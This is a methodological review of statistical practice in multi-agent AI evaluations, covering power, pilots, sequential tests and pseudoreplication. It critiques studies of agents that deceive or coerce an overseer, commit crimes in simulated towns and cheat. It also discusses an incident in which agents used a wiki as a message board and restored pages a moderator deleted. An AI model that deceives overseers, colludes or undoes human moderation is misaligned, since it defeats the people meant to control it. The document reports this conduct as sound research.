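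*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a table of minimum detectable effects for an experiment in which one agent tried to persuade, deceive or coerce another, in most settings an overseer that should reject its request. The researchers simulated their planned regression with variances from a pilot, increased by half to be safe. They used a strict significance threshold to allow for 216 tests. With one scenario and 40 usable runs per condition, no effect below 40 points could be detected with 80% power for a single pair of models. With 100 runs, the limit was about 25 points. Pooling all 18 pairs of models lowered the limit to about 10 points with 40 runs and 7 points with 100, so the design is much better at measuring average effects than at ranking pairs.

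### Why pilot estimates are weak

Every calculation so far needs an estimate of how much runs differ, which usually comes from a small pilot. Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*, warn that required sample sizes are very sensitive to the correlation within clusters, which small studies estimate imprecisely. To measure a rate of 30% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, an experimenter with five agents per run needs 24 runs if the correlation between agents in the same run is 0.1, 51 if it is 0.5 and 71 if it is 0.8.

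Estimating the variance of the run averages directly is no easier. With eight normally distributed runs, the 95% confidence interval for the variance goes from 0.44 to 4.1 times the estimate. If the estimate from such a pilot implies that 20 runs are needed, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 83. The estimate is even less reliable when cheating comes in rare outbreaks, because runs in a pilot without an outbreak will appear to hardly differ.

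A pilot also can't show how much an effect varies between settings if it leaves most of them out. Smith and colleagues ran their pilot in only one of their settings, and it suggested that the effect of persuasion varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 4 points. In the main experiment, the average effects in the three settings with an overseer were 16, 27 and 10 points.

Planning for the largest plausible correlation is safer. If the experimenter can't do that many runs, they should at least state in the plan the correlation above which the experiment will probably fail.

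### Adding runs as results arrive

When nobody knows how much results vary between runs, it makes sense to start with a few runs and add more if the result is unclear. But testing at the 0.05 level each time would produce too many false positives. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide 0.05 by that number. With three tests, after 8, 16 and 24 runs per model, each test uses a threshold of 0.0167. If the results are normally distributed and the tests are equally spaced, a threshold of 0.022 is strict enough, because later tests include the earlier data.

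Other methods let the experimenter check the results after every run, without setting a maximum number of runs in advance. Suppose the claim to test is that at most 10% of model A's runs contain cheating, and the experimenter suspects a rate of 40%. The experimenter starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.4/0.1 (4) after each run with cheating, and multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 (about 0.67) after each clean run. If the claim is true, the score doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The experimenter can therefore reject the claim as soon as the score reaches 20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5% no matter when the experiment stops.

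Cheating occurred in three of Model A's eight runs, which gives a final score of 8.4. If the next run contained cheating, the score would rise to 34 and the experimenter could stop. If the three runs with cheating had come first, the score would have reached 64 after the third. The experimenter has to choose the starting guess of 40% before seeing the data, but a poor guess makes the test slower without making it invalid.

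A *confidence sequence* applies the same idea to intervals. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to stop testing a model once the estimate is precise enough. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) extends this to several models and controls the family-wise error rate after every complete repetition. The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider than ordinary ones with the same number of runs. In group experiments, each update should use a finished run.

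### What three to five runs can support

Some experiments are so expensive that only a few runs are possible. The strongest claim they can support is that a behavior can occur. One confirmed case of collusion shows that these agents can collude in this setup, with no need for a statistical test. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) takes this approach with research agents that are expensive to run, and describes its benchmark as a probe for discoveries, not a leaderboard. On one problem, success depended on a non-obvious change to the training objective, which the agent found in two of four runs. This shows that the agent can find the change, but the 95% confidence interval for how often it does so is 7% to 93%.

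The absence of misconduct is much harder to establish than its presence. After three clean runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of runs with misconduct is 63%, and after five it is 45%.

A few runs can also be enough to detect very large differences. If all agents within a run act alike and model B never cheats, model A must cheat in about 83% of runs for the permutation test to have 80% power with five runs per model. With four runs per model it must cheat in 95%, and with three the test cannot give a significant result. Much smaller differences can be detected when results vary little between runs. One of the coding agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of tasks with random sampling and 20.4% without it. The standard deviation between runs was about 1 point in both cases, so three runs of each would have made the difference clear.

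Finally, researchers who run small experiments can help others plan larger ones by publishing the result of every run. *ORAgentBench* (2026) has three repetitions and uses their standard deviations only to describe those runs. This caution is justified because the true standard deviation could be half or six times the one estimated from three normally distributed runs. Later researchers can still combine the individual results with their own.

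## How have published evaluations misstated their uncertainty?

Most published evaluations of AI agents give only totals or averages, not the result of every run, so readers who calculate their own error bars have to rely on the authors' choice of what counts as one observation. The cases below range from a study with no error bars to one with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. In most of them, the data support a narrower claim than the one in the text.

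### Crime counts from one run per town

Akkil and colleagues ran each of their five simulated towns of ten agents "several times" but reported results from only one run per town. The main text of the paper does not give the number of runs. In a blog post about the study, they gave totals of 683 crimes for the Gemini town, 352 for the town that mixed four models, 183 for Grok, 2 for GPT-5-mini and 0 for Claude.

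The paper contradicts itself about what these totals mean. When it defines the crime count, it says that a high count under identical rules shows that the tendency to coerce others comes from the model and not from the environment. In its limitations section, it says that it makes no statistical claims about rankings and that its observations are illustrations, not causal claims about the models. The blog post also disclaims causal conclusions, but suggests that agents optimised for creativity may be "structurally predisposed to behavioral instability". Its evidence is one town out of five, the Gemini town, which had both the richest conversations and the most crime.

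The Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) presented the totals as the outcomes of five simulations and did not mention the other runs or the caveats. Claude ranks ahead of GPT-5-mini by two crimes, and the agents in GPT-5-mini's town all died within seven days.

With one run per town, we can't estimate how much the totals vary from run to run. Crimes in one town are overdispersed because a few agents commit most of them. In the mixed town, two of the ten agents committed 216 of 237 crimes. The margin of error for the total of 683 crimes is therefore larger than the roughly ±51 it would be if the crimes were independent events.

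That figure of 237 comes from the paper's breakdown by agent, but the blog post gives 352 for the same town. The gap may come from a different run or a different way of counting. It is about three times the margin of error that a total of 352 would have if the crimes were independent.

Crime counts also depend on how long the agents are alive to commit crimes. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, which the paper attributes to either saturation or growing restraint among the agents. According to the blog post, the curve levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Fewer living agents would commit fewer crimes even if the survivors had not become more restrained.

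The most influential conclusion is that agents adopt the norms of those around them, which the researchers call normative drift. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in the mixed town, out of 8,168 actions, and one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed all three. If exactly one of the 12 Claude agents in the two towns was going to offend, there was a one in six chance that it would be one of the two in the mixed town, even without any drift. This calculation still overstates the evidence for drift, because it treats agents in the same town as independent.

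The Grok agents' crime rate was 0.4% of actions in the mixed town and 4.6% in their own town. The paper attributes the lower rate to restraint by law-abiding neighbours, but it compares only one run of each town, and one agent committed nine of the Grok agents' ten crimes in the mixed town. Each agent in the mixed town also had its own role, so a difference between agents of different models could come from the role or the model. Even agents of the same model differed widely, with the three Gemini agents committing 114, 102 and 3 crimes.

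The published data do show that Gemini and Grok agents can commit many crimes in this environment despite explicit rules against them, and that a town of Claude agents can go 15 days without any. The unpublished runs could support more claims. If there were four runs of each town, and every Gemini run had more crimes than every Claude run, the exact permutation test would give p = 0.029 for that pair. Comparing all ten pairs of towns with a Bonferroni or Holm correction would need at least six runs of each town. The researchers have already done the extra runs and could publish the totals in a small table.

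### Agents as the sample in the clone experiment

Zheng and colleagues treat the run as the independent unit in their main comparison, but not in several of their other results.

One of these results concerns how well agents predict each other's decisions. After 30 rounds of conversation, each of 64 agents (eight runs of eight agents) predicted how a member of its own group and a member of the other group would divide the budget. In the Greenfield scenario, the average error was 4.18 percentage points for the agent's own group and 7.10 for the other group. In Riverton, the errors were 3.25 and 6.15 points. A Wilcoxon test, which ranks the paired differences by size, used the 64 agents as the sample and gave one-sided p-values of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ and 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

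Eight runs can't provide evidence that strong without further assumptions. If each run contributes its average difference, a test that flips the signs of the eight differences can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/2⁸, or 0.0039. Counting the two groups in each run separately doesn't give 16 independent observations, even though the groups never talked to each other, because an agent's error for the other group depends on what that group decided.

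A difference of about three points may well appear in all eight runs, and the effect would then be significant at the run level too. Its meaning is less clear, because the agents had read messages from their own group and none from the other, so they may simply have had more information. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as supporting evidence.

The unit of analysis also matters for the paper's formal verdicts. Zheng and colleagues call an outcome positive only if it passes a series of *gates*. For the personality questionnaire, the answers of interacting agents must drift more than those of two comparison groups, one with briefs but no interaction and one with neither. The gates use an older analysis that treats agents as observations, combining Welch's t-test on individual agents with a bootstrap that resamples runs and then agents within them.

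The table compares p-values calculated from individual agents with what the runs can support. "At least" marks the smallest p-value that an exact test on runs could give.

| Comparison | Runs | p, counting agents | p, counting runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting own group against other group, Greenfield | 8 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | at least 0.0039 |
| Predicting own group against other group, Riverton | 8 | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | at least 0.0039 |
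| Drift, interaction against neither brief nor interaction, Greenfield | 8 and 3 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Drift, interaction against neither brief nor interaction, Riverton | 8 and 3 | 0.002 | 0.055 |
| Drift with the memory module off, Greenfield | 3 and 3 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.10 |
| Drift with the memory module off, Riverton | 3 and 3 | 0.0019 | 0.10 |
| Consistency of wording, interaction against briefs only, Riverton | 8 and 5 | below 10⁻⁷ | at least 0.0008 |

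In Riverton, the drift passes one of its gates with p = 0.002, but the exact test on runs gives 0.055, just above the usual threshold. A bootstrap over runs gives an interval of 0.22 to 1.08 for the difference, which excludes zero, but bootstrap intervals are much too narrow with only three runs in one condition. So whether Riverton passes this gate depends on the method. The main comparison, between interaction and briefs alone, is significant at the run level in both scenarios, so it doesn't have this problem.

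The low correlations that Zheng and colleagues measured between agents in the same run don't justify these tests, because the estimates are too imprecise and cover only drift in questionnaire answers. Their own thesis is that interaction destroys independence.

The same mistake affects a claim about other models. Zheng and colleagues tested five more models in two scenarios, comparing the interaction condition with the condition that had neither briefs nor interaction. They found significant differences in five of the ten comparisons and argue that chance alone would produce only 0.5 on average. That average assumes a 5% false-positive rate, which tests on agents have only if the agents are independent. Each condition had three runs, so none of the ten differences could have been significant in an exact two-sided test on runs.

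Their better argument comes from averaging the two scenarios for each model and comparing interaction with briefs alone. All five models drift more with interaction. A sign test with models as the units gives a one-sided p of 1/32 (0.031) and a two-sided p of 0.062, which is modest evidence that the direction holds across models.

The paper reports both kinds of p-value for several comparisons and says that conclusions from the experiment without the memory module should be based on the run-level tests. Readers can therefore see how much the choice of unit affects the p-values, which most papers don't make possible.

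### The wiki incident

In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board for about six weeks, while a volunteer moderator deleted their pages by hand. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed the public logs, which contain 14,591 page revisions and 3,103 agent names.

One aim was to test whether different agents tended to edit the same page at about the same time. The analysis counted pairs of revisions that two different agents made to the same page within 24 hours of each other. It then shuffled the agents' names among the revisions and checked how often the shuffled count was at least as high as the real one.

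In the first version, all 2,286,667 pairs came from different agents, with p = 0.0005. This was not evidence of coordination, because the program had removed all pairs by the same agent before the test began. The real count was therefore the highest possible, and almost any shuffle would lower it by putting one agent's name on both revisions of some pair. Nearly any data would have produced the smallest p-value possible with 2,000 shuffles, which is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005.

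Murtuza noticed the error because the count and the number of pairs were identical. The corrected version forms pairs regardless of who wrote the revisions, and leaves out general pages such as the front page and agents with fewer than five edits. Of the remaining 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (89%) came from different agents. This was significantly fewer than in the shuffled data, which reversed the original result. Agents tended to return to pages they were already editing.

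The correction removes the circularity, but the test still shuffles the wrong unit. Shuffling names among single revisions assumes that an agent's edits are unrelated, when an agent may edit a page several times in an hour and then disappear. Shuffling scatters those edits over six weeks and many pages, so the real data will contain more pairs by the same agent than the shuffled data, even if agents coordinate closely. The test therefore shows that agents work in sessions, not that they coordinate little. A better test would keep each session together and shuffle whole sessions. Murtuza acknowledges that the test is weaker than methods designed for networks, and separately confirms from the agents' messages that they did pass information to each other.

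A few busy pages can also dominate a count of pairs, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of revisions. Including eight general pages raised the total from 27,162 to 556,513 pairs, and the share of pairs by different agents from 89% to 95%. The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent observations.

### A p-value near 10⁻¹⁰⁷

Murtuza also tested whether activity on a page changed after the moderator deleted it. Across 3,969 deletions, pages had an average of 0.6 fewer revisions in the seven days after deletion than in the seven days before. A Wilcoxon test gave p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁷, and Murtuza concludes that deletion suppressed activity on the page more often than it provoked a response.

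The p-value is valid only if the 3,969 deletions are independent, but they all come from one moderator on one wiki during one incident, and whatever the agents were doing on a given day affected all of that day's deletions. According to the investigators Murtuza quotes, the moderator deleted an average of 100 pages a day, so the 3,969 deletions took about 40 days. If deletions on the same day were perfectly correlated, the effective sample size would be about 40 and the p-value would rise to roughly 0.03. The true correlation is unknown and probably lower, but using days instead of deletions as the unit could change the p-value by more than 100 orders of magnitude.

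The missing comparison group is a more serious problem. A moderator deletes recently written pages, so there is usually activity before a deletion. Suppose an agent creates a page on Monday, the moderator deletes it on Tuesday, and no agent would have edited it again anyway. The page has one revision in the week before and none in the week after, so the test records a decline of one revision although the deletion changed nothing. Many pages on the wiki must have been short-lived, as the average page had only 3.4 revisions. Such pages could easily account for an average decline of 0.6.

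Activity on these pages was lower after deletion. Testing whether deletion caused the decline would require comparing these pages with similar ones that the moderator left alone or deleted later. Even then, the result would describe only how one moderator affected one group of agents.

Murtuza's measurement of communication also has a weakness. A first search, for general English words such as "message" and "reply", found 33 revisions. Searching for words that the agents actually used, such as "relay" and "cohort", raised the count to 4,320, or 32% of revisions. A check of 132 flagged revisions found at least one strongly indicative term in each, but this mostly confirms that the search matched words on the list. It does not show how many messages the new list missed, and the first list had missed most of them.

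Some of the clearest evidence needs no statistical test. The logs link 62 revisions to the specific deletions they reversed. The same moderator had made all of those deletions, and agents using 53 different names restored the content. This shows that many agents restored deleted material, but not how often agents would do so elsewhere. Murtuza also deserves credit for describing the failed first analysis in detail, since other researchers could easily make the same mistake.

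### Rates in developers' own reports

Companies that develop AI models publish safety results in documents called model cards or system cards. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. Only one result gave the exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no rate of harm. None of the documents gave the information about dependence that a reader needs to interpret such a rate. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it does not cover cards published since May 2025.

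Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts and reported in its 2023 model card that four responses were judged more harmful than a standard refusal. These counts alone don't show how uncertain the rate is. If each prompt is one observation, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

The model answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses. The card counts four prompts as harmful but doesn't report how many responses were. A reader who divided four by 1,640 would get a rate of 0.24% and an upper limit of about 0.6%, both wrong. If a prompt counted as harmful whenever at least one of its five responses was, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. Kaur argues that the rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive responses.

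The card reports that in one of the four cases, about half of the sampled responses were affected, which suggests that responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. The 1,640 responses therefore carry less information than responses to 1,640 separate prompts would. The data support a claim about how many prompts of this kind can produce a harmful answer, but not a precise claim about how often users would see one.

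Mixing units is just as easy with groups of agents. In the example, 12 of model A's 40 agents cheated, and the cheating occurred in 3 of its 8 runs. Reporting "three incidents among 40 agents" would imply a rate of 7.5%, but 30% of the agents cheated and 37.5% of the runs were affected.

### A small study that states its limits

Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that they had only five seeds per setting in their survival game. They report averages per run with standard deviations across seeds, warn readers not to rely on small differences, and present their findings as hypotheses for further research. They also used the same seeds in every setting, so that different jobs would not explain differences between settings.

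Readers can check some of the claims using the published averages. In the basic game, agents chose the same job as another agent an average of 12.8 times per run when they competed and 8.6 times when they cooperated, with standard deviations of 3.9 and 2.3. Welch's method gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.7 to 9.1 for the difference. Because the interval includes zero, the data don't establish whether cooperation reduces these collisions. Hansen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their discussion.

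They are more confident that letting agents recommend actions to each other helps them coordinate. Without this discussion phase, collisions rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run in the competitive game and from 8.6 to 21.4 in the cooperative one. The 95% intervals for the increases are about 2 to 14 and 9 to 16, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The interpretation that discussion reduces collisions is less well supported than the statistics. Discussion uses energy, so agents survived longer without it, and more living agents have more opportunities to collide. In another experiment, agents could discuss but large models used no extra energy per token. All agents survived, and there were 19.2 collisions per run, close to the 20.0 without discussion. A rough calculation from the published averages, adjusting for the number of agents attempting jobs, suggests that in the competitive game two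 agents who attempted jobs in the same round collided about 9% of the time with or without discussion. In the cooperative game, the rate rose from about 7% with discussion to 9% without it. Discussion may still help, but much of the increase in total collisions without it seems to come from having more active agents.

Hansen and colleagues pool action frequencies across seeds and omit the results for individual seeds that a paired analysis would need. Readers can still tell how little data the paper has, which is the main thing missing from the reports of the simulated towns.

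### Reporting standards

Three recent standards address some of these problems, but only one asks directly about dependence.

| Standard | Main use | What it asks about uncertainty | What it asks about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks in companies' model reports | Uncertainty measures and the number of evaluation runs | Nothing in its summary checklist |
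| Evaluation Cards | Public benchmark results of all kinds | Whether settings are complete and whether scores from different sources agree | Not part of its four signals |
| Kaur's template | Safety tests that find no harmful behaviour | Exact counts, an upper limit and the smallest effect the test could detect | The unit, the correlation, the effective sample size and an adjusted limit |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard developed with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Companies that follow it report the number of test items, the exact model version and a comparison of automatic graders with human ones. They also report whether they stated in advance which results would prove their conclusions wrong. The standard's summary checklist would have required Akkil and colleagues to replace "several times" with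 a number.

The checklist would not catch pseudoreplication, however. A report could give model A's cheating rate as 30%, plus or minus 14 percentage points, and state that there were eight runs. This would supply both an uncertainty measure and a run count, even though the margin was calculated from the number of agents instead of the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation itself.

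Filling in checklists takes effort, and many researchers don't do it. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues therefore built software that automatically collects existing results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026). It checks whether a result includes the settings needed to reproduce it, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result and whether it is comparable with others.

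A survey of current evaluation practice found that at least one basic setting, such as how the model generated its text, was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. An error bar calculated from one organisation's runs does not include such differences.

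Evaluation Cards traces each score from a family of benchmarks down to a specific metric. For agent experiments, it would also need to trace scores to runs and the agents within them. Ghosh and colleagues already draw on a database that can store results for individual test items, so adding a run label might be a small change. Without that label, software can't distinguish 40 agents spread across eight runs from 40 separate tests.

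Kaur's template comes closest to what a group experiment needs. Researchers using it must name the unit of a trial, count events in that same unit, and estimate the correlation within clusters or give an upper bound for it. They must also report an exact interval, an interval that allows for clustering, and the result of a positive control.

The template was designed for prompts, so researchers have to adapt it. Its formula for the effective sample size uses the number of responses per prompt, which they should replace with the number of agents per run. Researchers should enter runs, not agents, as the independent trials, and use 1 as the upper bound for the correlation when no agent misbehaves. The template also has no fields for excluded runs, or for seeds and scenarios that several runs share.

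Reports on groups of agents should therefore add three items to any of these standards: how many runs the researchers planned, completed and excluded in each condition; which runs share a seed, scenario or saved history; and the result of every run. In the example, the last item is eight numbers per model, which readers can use to calculate the t interval and run the permutation test.
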